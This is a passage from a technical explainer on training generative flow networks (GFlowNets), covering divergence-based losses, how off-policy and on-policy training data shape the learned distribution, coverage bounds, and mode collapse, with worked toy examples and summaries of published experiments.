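In on-policy training, Ẑ still helps by reducing noise. Malkin and colleagues showed that updating log Ẑ is equivalent to updating a baseline, the running average that reinforcement learning methods often subtract from the reward signal to reduce noise. For a fixed sampler, the best value of log Ẑ is log Z minus the reverse KL. This explains the estimate of 8.7 above, since that sampler's reverse KL is 0.144 and log 10 − 0.144 = log 8.7. Niu and colleagues extended this result to every partly built object and used it to train a separate estimate of the remaining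 KL, which guides the sampler's updates.

With off-policy data, ∇log P_F(τ) no longer averages to zero, so an error in Ẑ can move the sampler in the wrong direction. Suppose that in the small case the sampler goes left half the time and makes all its later choices correctly, but Ẑ is 4 instead of 10. Its flow is then 2 on each side instead of 7.5 on the left and 2.5 on the right. Both flows are too low, so training on either side makes the sampler more likely to choose that side. The size of each update is proportional to the log error, which is 1.32 on the left and 0.22 on the right.

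With on-policy data, the average pushes are 0.5 × 1.32 = 0.66 to the left and 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 to the right, so the sampler correctly moves left. If only 10% of the training trajectories go left, the pushes are 0.1 × 1.32 = 0.13 to the left and 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.20 to the right, so the sampler moves right. This wrong move is temporary, because the same updates raise Ẑ. When every flow is correct, all the pushes are zero whatever the training data, so the choice of data doesn't change the ideal solution.

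### An early comparison

Malkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on problems where reverse KL had to use importance weights for off-policy data. Their smallest task was to sample causal graphs with up to five nodes. About 29,000 such graphs have five nodes, few enough to calculate the target exactly. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that stays finite even when the sampler never produces some objects.

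| Training method | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods did about equally well, as expected from their matching gradients. Off-policy data reduced the error of trajectory balance by a factor of about 500 on five nodes, but more than doubled the error of reverse KL. A modified form of detailed balance was about as accurate as off-policy trajectory balance, with an error of 0.0005 on five nodes.

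The molecule task gave the same ranking. The target distribution was too large to calculate, so the evaluation measured how closely the log probability of held-out molecules followed their log reward. Off-policy trajectory balance had the best fit, and off-policy reverse KL did worse than its on-policy version.

On a 128 × 128 grid with four modes, forward KL found all four sooner than trajectory balance but reproduced them less accurately. An off-policy version needed importance weights, as off-policy reverse KL did. On molecules, its average correlation never exceeded 0.1.

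### Building a loss from a chosen divergence

Fawkes and Hartford found a way to use forward KL and many other divergences without those weights. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the target, where u is the sampler's probability divided by the target's, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give reverse KL, forward KL and most other common divergences.

On the sampler's own output, the gradient of an f-divergence is the average of f′(u) · ∇log P_F. Now consider a loss L(Δ) that depends only on the log ratio Δ = log u. Its gradient on one sample is L′(Δ) · ∇log P_F. The two match on average if L′(Δ) = f′(e^Δ) − f′(1), since subtracting a constant changes nothing on-policy. Integrating from zero gives the loss:

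L(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ [ f′(e^t) − f′(1) ] dt.

For a GFlowNet, Δ is the log ratio inside the trajectory balance loss. For reverse KL, f(u) = u log u, so f′(e^t) − f′(1) = t and the loss is ½Δ², which is half the trajectory balance loss. Conversely, any strictly convex loss on Δ with its minimum at zero corresponds to some f-divergence. That minimum doesn't depend on the data, so the ideal solution is the same on-policy and off-policy.

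The losses differ in how they penalise probabilities that are too low and too high. Varying a parameter α changes one loss into another, and the last two columns give each loss when the sampler's probability is ten times too low or too high.

| Divergence | α | Loss | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Hellinger | 0.5 | 2Δ + 4e^(−Δ/2) − 4 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
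| Reverse KL (trajectory balance) | 1 | ½Δ² | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Pearson χ² | 2 | e^Δ − Δ − 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

A lower α therefore penalises the sampler more for giving too little probability to part of the target. But the penalty applies only to trajectories in the training data, so no choice of α can recover a mode missing from the data.

When Z is unknown, Fawkes and Hartford estimate it as the value that minimises the chosen loss on the batch. For reverse KL this is the VarGrad estimate. For forward KL it is the plain average of the ratios, so the batch with ratios of 15, 15, 5 and 5 gives an estimate of 10.

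### What the choice of loss changes in practice

On the 128 × 128 grid, samplers trained with the forward KL and Hellinger losses found all four modes and fitted the target sooner than those trained with trajectory balance. Samplers trained with the Pearson loss stayed at the first mode they found. The pattern was similar with on-policy and off-policy data.

Fawkes and Hartford then trained SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that builds only molecules that chemists could plausibly synthesise, on three drug targets with five runs per setting. Training was stable only with α much closer to 1. With α = 0.75 the molecules were more varied than with trajectory balance, and with α = 1.2 the sampler collapsed onto a few high-reward molecules. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training produced a larger share of high-reward molecules than trajectory balance in five of six comparisons. A larger share is useful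 for drug discovery, but it doesn't show that the sampler matched its target distribution more closely.

A test with handwritten digits came closer to measuring that. A diffusion model was adapted to produce only even digits, and a correct sampler would produce each of them about equally often. Training with the standard loss led to too many 0s and 6s, while several of the alternative losses gave a more balanced mix.

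They also trained four language models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with three runs per setting. Each model trained on responses from a version of itself 50 steps old. All of their losses trained stably and showed the same trade-off between reward and variety, while a tuned version of PPO was unstable. The differences in variety between models persisted on competition mathematics and medical questions, but all the models scored very poorly on both. The experiment measured reward and variety, so we can't tell from it how close any model came to its target distribution.

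*Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already connected losses to divergences, and its result also covers flow matching, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance. Its Linex(1) and Linex(1/2) losses are the forward KL and Hellinger losses in the table above. Its Shifted-Cosh loss is the sum of the forward KL and Pearson losses, so it penalises large errors heavily in both directions.

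One of their tasks was to generate 120-bit strings, where the reward was high near 60 hidden strings. They counted a hidden string as found when the sampler produced a string that differed from it in at most 30 bits. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, that found all 60 within 250,000 steps, with the median number of steps in brackets.

| Balance loss | Squared | Linex(1) | Linex(1/2) | Shifted-Cosh |
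|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 1 | 5 (98,000) | 5 (111,200) | 4 (92,200) |
| Detailed | 5 (13,400) | 5 (10,800) | 5 (11,700) | 0 |
| Subtrajectory | 4 (50,600) | 5 (20,300) | 5 (55,900) | 5 (90,000) |

Linex(1) was reliable with all three balance losses. But with the ordinary squared loss, switching from trajectory to detailed balance raised the number of successful runs from one to five, and these runs needed far fewer steps than those using any version of trajectory balance. The set-up may explain part of this improvement, because the detailed and subtrajectory versions also used reward information from partly built strings.

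Finding more modes did not ensure that the sampler got their proportions right. With trajectory balance, the rank correlation between the sampler's probabilities and the target's was 0.81 for the squared loss and 0.74 for Linex(1). However, Hu and colleagues excluded runs in which the sampler collapsed, so the squared-loss figure covers only its more successful runs.

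## How the training data change the distribution learned

A balance loss has the same ideal solution for any training data, provided the data cover every trajectory and the model can bring the loss to zero. If either condition fails, the distribution the sampler learns depends on the data.

The case with three objects, A, B and C, whose rewards are 6, 3 and 1, is small enough to show exactly how the training data change the distribution learned. To keep the algebra short, suppose the sampler now picks an object in a single choice, so each object has only one trajectory. The target probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We write q for the sampler's distribution.

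### When the data leave out an object

Suppose the training data contain A and B but never C. Trajectory balance then requires only that Ẑ · q(A) = 6 and Ẑ · q(B) = 3. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which makes three equations for four unknowns, so one unknown stays free. If c is the probability of C, every c from 0 up to (but not including) 1 gives zero loss, with

q(A) = 2(1 − c)/3, q(B) = (1 − c)/3, q(C) = c and Ẑ = 9/(1 − c).

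| q(C) | q(A) | q(B) | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 9 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 900 |

The data determine only that A is twice as likely as B. The final value of c depends on the network and its starting values. Suppose all three probabilities start at 1/3. If Ẑ starts at 1, the flows to A and B are 1/3 each, far below 6 and 3, so the first updates raise the probabilities of A and B and lower that of C. If Ẑ starts at 100, the flows are about 33 each, far too high, so the first updates move probability from A and B to C. VarGrad doesn't determine c either, because 6/q(A) equals 3/q(B) for every c.

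If we knew that Z was 10 and fixed Ẑ at that value, A and B would get exactly 0.6 and 0.3, leaving the correct 0.1 for C. Knowing Z therefore determines the total probability of the missing objects, but not how it is divided among them. If C were two objects with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, either could get the whole 0.1 without raising the loss.

### When the model can't fit every object

Now suppose the data contain all three objects, but the model has to give B and C the same probability, like the graph network that couldn't tell two choices apart. Let f be the flow that it sends to each of them, and let w be B's share of the data on B and C. Training can still match A's flow exactly, so what remains is to minimise

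w · (log f − log 3)² + (1 − w) · (log f − log 1)².

The minimum is at log f = w · log 3, so f = 3^w. The total flow is then Ẑ = 6 + 2 · 3^w, and q(A) = 6/(6 + 2 · 3^w). The table gives the result for three datasets, each with A making up a third of the data.

| B's share of the data on B and C | q(A) | q(B) = q(C) | Total variation from target | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.136 | 0.164 | 0.07 |
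| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.183 | 0.117 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.527 | 0.236 | 0.136 | 0.07 |

All three datasets have full support and A's own flow is always correct, yet A's probability ranges from 0.53 to 0.73. The two lopsided datasets produce a lower loss but a worse sampler than the third, because most of their data come from one of the two objects, which the model can fit well.

On-policy training gives the middle row, since this sampler produces B and C equally often. That row is also the distribution with the lowest reverse KL that the model can reach. Data drawn from the target itself would have w = 0.75 and give q(A) = 0.568, which is still below the target's 0.6. Minimising forward KL would give q(A) = 0.6 and 0.2 for each of B and C.

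### How coverage limits the error

In practice, training usually ends with a loss that is small but not zero. In their 2026 theory of GFlowNet training, Hu and colleagues proved how far the sampler can then be from the target. For trajectory balance, the bound is

KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q) ≤ c_ν · √(2 · max(ν/μ) · L).

- The left side is the symmetric KL, the sum of the reverse and forward KL between the sampler's finished objects and the target.
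- L is half the average trajectory balance loss over the training distribution. If L is 0.001, the typical log error is √0.002, or about 0.045, so a typical flow is off by about 4.5%.
- μ is the training distribution.
- ν describes where the sampler and the target disagree. For each trajectory, we take the absolute difference between its probabilities under the two, and then rescale these differences so that they add up to 1.
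- c_ν is the sum of the differences before rescaling. It is twice the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions, so it is at most 2.
- max(ν/μ) is the coverage ratio. It is large if some trajectory accounts for much of the disagreement but little of the data, and infinite if such a trajectory never appears in the data.

With L = 0.001 and c_ν = 2, a coverage ratio of 10 gives a bound of 0.28, and a ratio of 1,000,000 gives 89. The second bound is useless as a guarantee, because even the earlier sampler that nearly missed C had a symmetric KL of only 0.22. L would have to be 100,000 times smaller to bring the bound back to 0.28 at the higher ratio.

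To prove the bound, let h(τ) be the log error in the flow along a trajectory. The log ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the sampler and the target is h(τ) + log(Z/Ẑ). The symmetric KL between the trajectory distributions is the sum, over all trajectories, of the difference in probability times this log ratio. The differences sum to zero, so the constant log(Z/Ẑ) drops out, and an error in Ẑ alone does not affect the symmetric KL. The remaining sum is at most c_ν times the average of |h| under ν. That average is at most the square root of the average of h² under ν, and the average of h² under ν is at most max(ν/μ) times the average of h² under μ.

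We can test the bound on the sampler with probabilities 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. With Ẑ = 9.09, its flows to A and B are exactly right, but its flow to C is 0.09 instead of 1, and C accounts for half of the disagreement.

| Training data | L | Coverage ratio | Bound | Actual symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 0.96 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| C once in 10,000 | 0.0003 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

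The sampler is the same in both rows, but its loss is about 3,300 times smaller in the second. Anyone looking only at the loss would conclude that the second run had converged.

The gap is wider for the object hidden among 1,048,576, which holds half of the target's probability. Suppose the sampler and the training data are both uniform, and Ẑ is 1,048,576. Every flow is then correct except the one to the hidden object, and L is 0.00009. The coverage ratio is about 524,000, the bound is 9.8, and the actual symmetric KL is 6.9. L is an average over the whole training distribution, but a run that draws 10,000 trajectories will usually miss the hidden object, and its measured loss will then be exactly zero.

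Calculating the coverage ratio requires knowing the target, so nobody can use the theorem to certify a sampler on a real problem. The theorem does show why the loss alone isn't enough to certify one either. Hu and colleagues compare the theorem with a result by Lei and colleagues that doesn't involve coverage. If every trajectory's log error is at most a, the total variation distance is at most 1 − e^(−2a), or 0.18 for a = 0.1. But that limit on the error must also hold for trajectories that never appear in the data.

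A bound of the same form holds for detailed balance, with single steps in place of trajectories. The factor c_ν can then be as large as twice the length of the longest trajectory, which is 40 if the longest trajectory has 20 steps.

### Limited models and shifting data

When a model can't fit every flow, training stops with an error of size ε left over, which no small change in the weights can reduce. At such a point, the theory of Hu and colleagues limits the symmetric KL to

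c_ν · √max(ν/μ) · ε.

Poor coverage therefore makes the limits of the model matter more.

This explains why, in the case where B and C must have equal probability, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces ε but increases the symmetric KL. With w = 0.5, ε is 0.45 and the coverage ratio is 1.5, which gives a bound of 0.13. The actual symmetric KL is 0.11. With w = 0.1, ε falls to 0.27, but B makes up only a fifteenth of the data, so the coverage ratio rises to 7.5. The bound is then 0.24, and the actual value is 0.17.

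Training on shifting data converges at the same rate as training on fixed data if the shifts don't undo too much of each step's progress. Hu and colleagues express this as the condition

C · K / √λ < 1.

C measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the training distribution. K is how far that distribution moves for each unit the sampler moves, and it is 1 when training uses the current sampler's output. λ measures how strongly the gradient responds to errors the model can still correct.

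Taking a fixed share of the data from a distribution that never changes lowers C, but only slightly if the share is small. A 5% share multiplies C by √0.95, which lowers it by about 2.5%. Taking half of each batch from a frozen replay buffer lowers it by 29%. Collecting data with a copy of the sampler that makes only a tenth of each update lowers K to 0.1. Copying the sampler once every ten steps doesn't have the same effect, because each copy brings in all the accumulated changes at once.

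These changes also alter μ, which changes the coverage ratio and λ, so a more stable training distribution isn't always better. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may converge without it.

### An experiment on 72,296 graphs

*Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) tested the effect of the training data two years before this theory appeared. The objects were all graphs with up to seven nodes, where each node has one of two colours. There are only 72,296 such graphs, so a computer can calculate the sampler's exact probability for every one of them in about ten seconds.

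They used three rewards of increasing difficulty, plus a constant reward of 1 as a baseline:

- **Counting** depends only on how many nodes there are of each colour.
- **Neighbours** depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour.
- **Cliques** depends on how many groups of four nodes have an edge between every pair and at least three nodes of the same colour.

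The log rewards on these three tasks lie between −10 and 0, so one graph can be up to 22,000 times as likely as another. Except where noted below, training used subtrajectory balance and a backward policy that chose uniformly among the possible steps.

In the main comparison, Atanackovic and Bengio didn't let the sampler build its own training trajectories. They drew a finished graph and took it apart at random to get a trajectory. They compared five ways of drawing the graph:

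- every graph equally often;
- in proportion to its reward;
- in proportion to the sampler's current probability for it;
- in proportion to the absolute error in that probability;
- in proportion to the squared error in the logarithm of that probability.

The third option resembles on-policy training but isn't the same, because the sampler may favour different routes to a graph from those random disassembly produces.

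On the counting task, drawing training graphs uniformly or by reward usually worked best. On the two harder tasks, the results depended heavily on how the training graphs were drawn, and some runs did badly at learning the target distribution even though the data included every graph. The samplers from those runs still gave accurate implicit estimates of a graph's reward, calculated by multiplying the estimated flow through the graph by the probability of stopping there.

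In a second experiment, Atanackovic and Bengio mixed on-policy and uniform data. They first trained a separate policy on the constant reward, so that it reached every graph about equally often. They then collected trajectories from a mixture that weighted this policy by α and the current sampler by 1 − α at every step. On the neighbours and cliques tasks, even a small α could make the learned distribution worse, although the reward estimates were most accurate at α = 1. Small changes in α had little effect on the counting task.

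This conflict didn't appear on a 64 × 64 grid or on strings of up to 15 bits, where samplers learned the target adequately from all five kinds of data, even with a tenth of the objects held out. There are 65,535 such strings, almost as many as there are graphs, so the number of objects can't explain the difference. Atanackovic and Bengio suggest that the grid and string tasks are less complex than the graph task.

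The coverage theorem explains part of this. Uniform data and the average error of the reward estimates both weight every graph equally, so it makes sense that training on uniform data reduces that error. The target concentrates its probability on high-reward graphs, which may be a small part of uniform data. If so, errors on those graphs add little to the average loss but change the distribution a lot. A graph's probability also depends on every choice along the trajectories that lead to it, while its reward estimate uses only the network's output at that graph.

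The theorem doesn't explain why on-policy data did better. A high coverage ratio only makes a large error possible, and on-policy data also have poor coverage wherever the sampler gives too little probability. Uniform data covered every trajectory in these runs, so a loss of zero would have guaranteed that the sampler learned the target. The runs that failed must therefore have ended with a loss above zero. The theorem takes the final loss as given, so it can't predict which data make that likely.

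### What happened to graphs the sampler never trained on

Atanackovic and Bengio also held out a tenth of the graphs. They randomly picked graphs with at least six nodes and removed each one along with every graph that could grow out of it, so whole branches were missing from the training data. Learning the target was then difficult on all three tasks with all five kinds of data.

The samplers ranked the held-out graphs well. With trajectory balance, the rank correlation between their probabilities and the true rewards was 0.88 on cliques, 0.96 on neighbours and 0.95 on counting. For a network trained only to predict the reward, the correlations were 0.92, 0.98 and 0.98. The ranking was less reliable among the best hundred held-out graphs, where the correlations with trajectory balance were 0.67, 0.86 and 0.24.

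As the three-object case would suggest, the samplers gave the held-out graphs far too much probability in total and the training graphs fairly little, which corresponds to a high value of c. The error got worse as the training set grew, with the high-reward held-out graphs taking up more of the probability. Atanackovic and Bengio attribute the problem to Z being free. They conclude that simply applying GFlowNet losses to a fixed dataset doesn't work, though they point out that the ranking could still help someone who only wants to find good objects.

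### Training on a fixed dataset

Fixed datasets are common because measuring a new reward may require a laboratory experiment or a human judgement. The usual solution is to train a second network, called a proxy, on the dataset to predict rewards. The sampler can then use the proxy's estimate for any object. In the three-object case, an estimate of C's reward would supply the missing equation, but if the estimate is wrong, the sampler will match the wrong target.

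COFlowNet, an earlier method without a proxy, penalises flow along steps that don't occur in the dataset. This amounts to setting c close to zero, so the sampler stays near the dataset and can't compensate for gaps in it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Proxy*, tried to do better with a method called TD-GFN (trajectory-distilled GFlowNet). It uses the recorded trajectories, as well as the rewards at their ends, to judge which steps are worth taking:

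1. It resamples the recorded trajectories in proportion to their rewards, so that they look more like the output of a good sampler.
2. It trains one network to imitate these trajectories and another to tell the imitations from the originals. The second network provides a score for every possible step, including steps that never occur in the data.
3. It removes the steps with very low scores from the set of allowed choices.
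4. It draws finished objects from the dataset in proportion to their rewards, and uses the scores to choose a likely route back to the start. The sampler trains on these trajectories with the recorded rewards.

The scores determine which trajectories the sampler trains on but never replace a reward in the loss, which limits the damage from a wrong score. Chen and colleagues proved that if removing steps makes some objects unreachable, the total variation distance between the old and new targets equals the share of the total reward that those objects held. The remaining objects keep their correct proportions. Removing C, for example, would give a distance of 0.1 and leave A and B at two to one.

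The main test used the four-dimensional grid, which has 4,096 cells and 16 modes. Each of the main datasets had 1,500 trajectories. The "Expert" set came from a well-trained GFlowNet. The "Bad" set came from one trained on an inverted reward, R^(−0.1), which makes the worst cells about twice as likely as the best. Both sets contained the true rewards, but the Bad set included only 6 of the 16 modes.

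Trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance all did poorly when Chen and colleagues applied them directly to these datasets, even the Expert set. TD-GFN found all 16 modes on both. On the Expert set it needed fewer than 5,000 state visits, about a sixth as many as the other methods needed. When the training data were only 30 expert trajectories covering 5 modes, COFlowNet's error fell and then rose as it overfitted, while TD-GFN's error kept falling.

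TD-GFN did not train on the rewards of the ten modes missing from the Bad set. It could still find those modes because the corners of the grid resemble one another, so steps that lead towards one corner are informative about the rest. The hidden object among a million has no such pattern, so the same method would have no information to help find it.

Chen and colleagues report the average absolute error per cell, which looks small because there are 4,096 cells. The better methods achieved an average of roughly 0.0001, which corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.2.

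TD-GFN's performance depended on the trajectories in the data as well as the objects. Chen and colleagues kept the same finished cells but replaced the trajectories with ones sampled backwards from those cells, uniformly at random at each step, and TD-GFN then performed very poorly. Trajectories chosen to avoid the low-reward centre of the grid worked better, but not as well as the original GFlowNet trajectories. The method therefore needs informative trajectories, which a plain list of measured molecules doesn't provide.

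On a molecule task with 1,500 recorded trajectories, the best 1,000 of 5,000 molecules sampled from TD-GFN had an average reward of 6.81. Training directly on the dataset gave 6.47, and training with a proxy gave 6.64. A sampler that could query the true reward function reached 6.80. These results are good evidence that TD-GFN can find high-reward molecules, but the test didn't measure whether it sampled molecules in the right proportions.

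### What theory promises about unseen objects

A sampler for 10^16 molecules has to be right about objects that it has never produced. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, asked when a low training loss implies a low loss on new trajectories. If the n training trajectories are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the loss can never exceed M, then with probability 1 − η the average loss on new draws from that distribution is at most

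average training loss + a term for the flexibility of the model + M · √(log(1/η) / (2n)).

This result covers trajectories that are missing from the data but that the training distribution could have produced, so it does not apply to C if that distribution never produces C.

Combining this bound with the coverage theorem shows how many trajectories the guarantee could require. Suppose L can't exceed 1 and we want 95% confidence. At a coverage ratio of 10, an L of 0.001 gave a bound of 0.28 on the symmetric KL. Bringing the last term alone down to 0.001 would take 1.5 million trajectories. At a ratio of 1,000,000, the same bound on the symmetric KL would take about 1.5 × 10^16. These numbers come from worst-case bounds, so actual training may need far fewer.

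GFlowNets rarely train on independent draws from a fixed distribution, as Krichel and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore proved a second bound, for a sampler whose average loss on its own output is ℓ. If we know Z, its average loss on trajectories from the target is at most

(M/√2) · ℓ^(1/4) + ℓ.

The fourth root makes this bound weak. If ℓ is 0.0001 and M is 100, which allows log errors of up to 10, the bound is about 7. Knowing Z is also essential, because a sampler that never produces C and has learned Ẑ = 9 has zero loss on its own samples, however large its loss is on samples from the target.

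*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) estimates how many training trajectories a GFlowNet needs. For trajectory balance, the number grows in proportion to the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target and under the training distribution. With uniform data, this ratio is 1.8 in the three-object case and about 524,000 for the hidden object. The result doesn't carry over directly to the usual losses, because Yu analysed a loss that squares the relative error instead of the difference in logarithms. Another of Yu's bounds grows with the number of partly built and finished objects multiplied by the length of the trajectories. For a space of 10^16 molecules, that is worse than checking every molecule once, so the bound can't explain why samplers sometimes succeed on such spaces.

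Experiments provide better evidence that the networks can generalise. Atanackovic and Bengio calculated the correct step probabilities for their graphs and trained networks to predict them directly, without a balance loss. With a tenth of the graphs held out, these networks recovered the target about as well as samplers trained online on the whole space, and sometimes better. The comparison slightly favours these networks, because the correct probabilities already contain information about the held-out rewards. Still, it suggests that ordinary networks can represent the correct probabilities, and that much of the difficulty is in learning them from a reward given at the end.

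They also shuffled the rewards among the graphs and recalculated the correct probabilities. The networks then learned much more slowly, with a delay before their progress sped up. Completely random step probabilities were even harder to learn, and the networks made almost no progress at first. So the choices are learnable partly because of the pattern in the reward and partly because of the way graphs grow out of one another. The way graphs grow still helps when the reward has no pattern, but it can't be used to predict which unseen graphs have high rewards.

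Krichel and colleagues tested generalisation on a two-dimensional grid with nine modes. They hid randomly chosen cells by skipping every trajectory that passed through any of them, then checked how well the sampler reconstructed the hidden parts of the reward. Detailed balance did slightly better than trajectory balance.

The structure of a problem sometimes provides information about unmeasured rewards. *Signal from Structure* (2026) uses rewards with diminishing returns, where an element adds less to a large set than to a small one. The rewards measured so far then give upper bounds on the rewards of many other objects, and the sampler can train on these bounds as if they were rewards. On random graphs, samplers trained this way matched the target more closely than the other methods did, even though the bounds can be arbitrarily loose. A version that favoured objects with high bounds did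 about as well. *Signal from Structure* attributes the improvement mainly to the number of additional training examples, and takes this as evidence that the amount of data matters most in learning the target.

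## Training on the sampler's own output

The GFlowNet library torchgfn trains on-policy by default, according to its guide *Off-Policy Training and Replay Buffers*. Each batch comes from the current sampler, so what the sampler has learned so far determines which samples it can learn from next.

Suppose a target has two modes, A and B, each with a reward of 1, and B is harder to reach. An untrained sampler mostly produces A. If Ẑ starts at 1, the flow to A is below its reward, so training on any trajectory to A raises A's probability and lowers B's. The next batch contains more of A and less of B. Eventually the flow to A matches its reward, and the loss on trajectories to A is zero. The flow to B is still wrong, but only trajectories to B produce a loss that can correct it, and the sampler now rarely generates them.

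Let b be the sampler's probability for B. If the flow to A is exactly right, the flow to B is b/(1 − b), and a trajectory to B has loss (log[b/(1 − b)])².

| B's probability | Loss on a trajectory to B | Average loss | Total variation from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 191 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |

The average loss falls as the sampler gets worse. In the last row, a sample of 10,000 trajectories has a 1% chance of including B, so the measured loss is usually zero. The gradient is still right on average, but one trajectory in a million produces a very large update and the rest produce none.

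*Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss in the same way, into an easy region and a hard one. Once the sampler fits the easy region, the remaining training signal is proportional to how often the data reach the hard region. In one test, a point takes 30 steps on a 31 × 31 grid, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Random moves from the centre usually end close to it, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 cells along each axis. When the target was a pair of rings, a single GFlowNet learned the inner ring and missed the outer one. Diffusion samplers trained on their own output can collapse in a similar way.

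### A chain with a large reward at each end

Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, reduced the problem to a chain of 100 states. The sampler starts at the first state and, at each one, either stops or moves to the next. Stopping earns a reward of 101 at the first or last state and 1 at any of the 98 between them. The rewards add up to 300, so a correct sampler stops at the first state with probability 101/300, about 0.337. Each state has its own adjustable stopping probability, so the model can represent the target exactly.

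An untrained sampler stops with probability 0.5 at each state, so it reaches the far end with probability 0.5^99, or about once in 6 × 10^29 trajectories. The first updates lower this probability further, because the reward of 101 at the start is easy to find. A sampler that has fitted only the first state and one middle state stops immediately about 98% of the time.

Training still finds the far end, because the middle states have equal rewards and fitting them makes the trajectories longer. When the sampler stops with probability 1/2 at each state, it produces the second middle state half as often as the first. To make the two equally likely, it has to lower the stopping probability at the first to 1/3. Including a third middle state lowers that probability to 1/4, and so on.

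Suppose the sampler has fitted m middle states and still has a probability of 1/2 of stopping at the last one. The flow is then 101 at the start, 1 at each fitted middle state, and 1 for everything beyond. The probability of going beyond the fitted states is therefore 1/(102 + m).

| Middle states fitted | Stops at once | Goes beyond them | Untrained sampler goes that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 in 112 | 1 in 2,048 |
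| 50 | 0.66 | 1 in 152 | 1 in 2 × 10^15 |
| 98 | 0.51 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 6 × 10^29 |

Each state the sampler fits makes the next one reachable. Progress is slow because fewer than one trajectory in a hundred provides new information, and the sampler must lower its stopping probability at every earlier middle state to fit each new one. Malek and colleagues found that on-policy training reached the far end after about 190,000 trajectories, or roughly 1,900 for each middle state. On this simplified account, 10 to 17 of those 1,900 would have gone beyond the states already fitted.

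Just before that discovery, the sampler can have almost no loss on its own output while missing a third of the target's probability. Afterwards, the flow to the far end must rise from about 1 to 101, and all of it must pass through every middle state. The stopping probability must therefore fall from about 1/2 to 1/102 at the last middle state, and from about 1/99 to 1/199 at the first. Training had not converged after 200,000 trajectories, but only about 10,000 of those came after the discovery.

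The small rewards in the middle states matter a great deal. If each were 0.001, a sampler that had fitted 50 of these states would go past them in only about one in 101,000 trajectories.

### Grids with sparse rewards

Malek and colleagues then trained on-policy on grids with high rewards near the corners and a reward of only 0.0001 in the low-reward cells. Their published errors fall as the two-dimensional grids grow, but this may not be an improvement, because the errors appear to be averages per cell and a larger grid has more cells. Multiplying each error by the number of cells and halving the result gives the total variation distance in the last column.

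| Grid | Modes | Published error | Total variation from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 4 | 0.00146 | 0.75 |
| 64 × 64 | 4 | 0.000366 | 0.75 |
| 144 × 144 | 4 | 0.0000723 | 0.75 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.000113 | 0.01 |
| 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 16 | 0.000417 | 0.85 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.0000286 | 0.94 |

A sampler that reproduces only one of four equal modes has a total variation distance of 0.75 from the target. With only one of sixteen, the distance is 0.94. So the samplers seem to have stayed at a single corner on every two-dimensional grid and on the largest four-dimensional one. They learned the target well only on the smallest four-dimensional grid, where neighbouring corners are a few steps apart.

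On-policy trajectory balance found all four modes on the 128 × 128 grid that Malkin and colleagues used, where the background reward was ten times as high. Results also depend on the loss. When Madan and colleagues lowered the background reward to 0.0001, trajectory balance missed modes on every grid larger than 8 × 8, while subtrajectory balance still did well. Subtrajectory balance also visited new cells sooner on an easier version of the grid, so a better loss can improve the data a sampler generates for its own training.

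### What it costs to reach a rare mode

Suppose the sampler produces a mode with probability e, and its policy stays the same. The first success comes at trajectory k with probability (1 − e)^(k−1) · e. The average waiting time is therefore

Σ k · e · (1 − e)^(k−1) = 1/e.

If the path to a mode has N steps that the sampler takes with probability 0.01 each, the sampler needs 100^N trajectories on average to reach it. After that many trajectories, there is still about a 37% chance of having missed the mode.

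If each trajectory reaches the mode with probability e, a batch of B trajectories finds it with probability 1 − (1 − e)^B, which is about B · e when B · e is small. Doubling the batch then roughly halves the expected number of batches but leaves the expected number of trajectories at 1/e. One more required step with probability 0.01 makes e 100 times smaller, which a batch 64 times larger doesn't fully offset.

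Larger batches can be worse than smaller ones, because the sampler learns nothing between trajectories in the same batch. If the untrained sampler in the chain drew all 190,000 trajectories at once, the longest would probably end around the eighteenth state. When the sampler was updated along the way, it reached the hundredth state after about the same number of trajectories.

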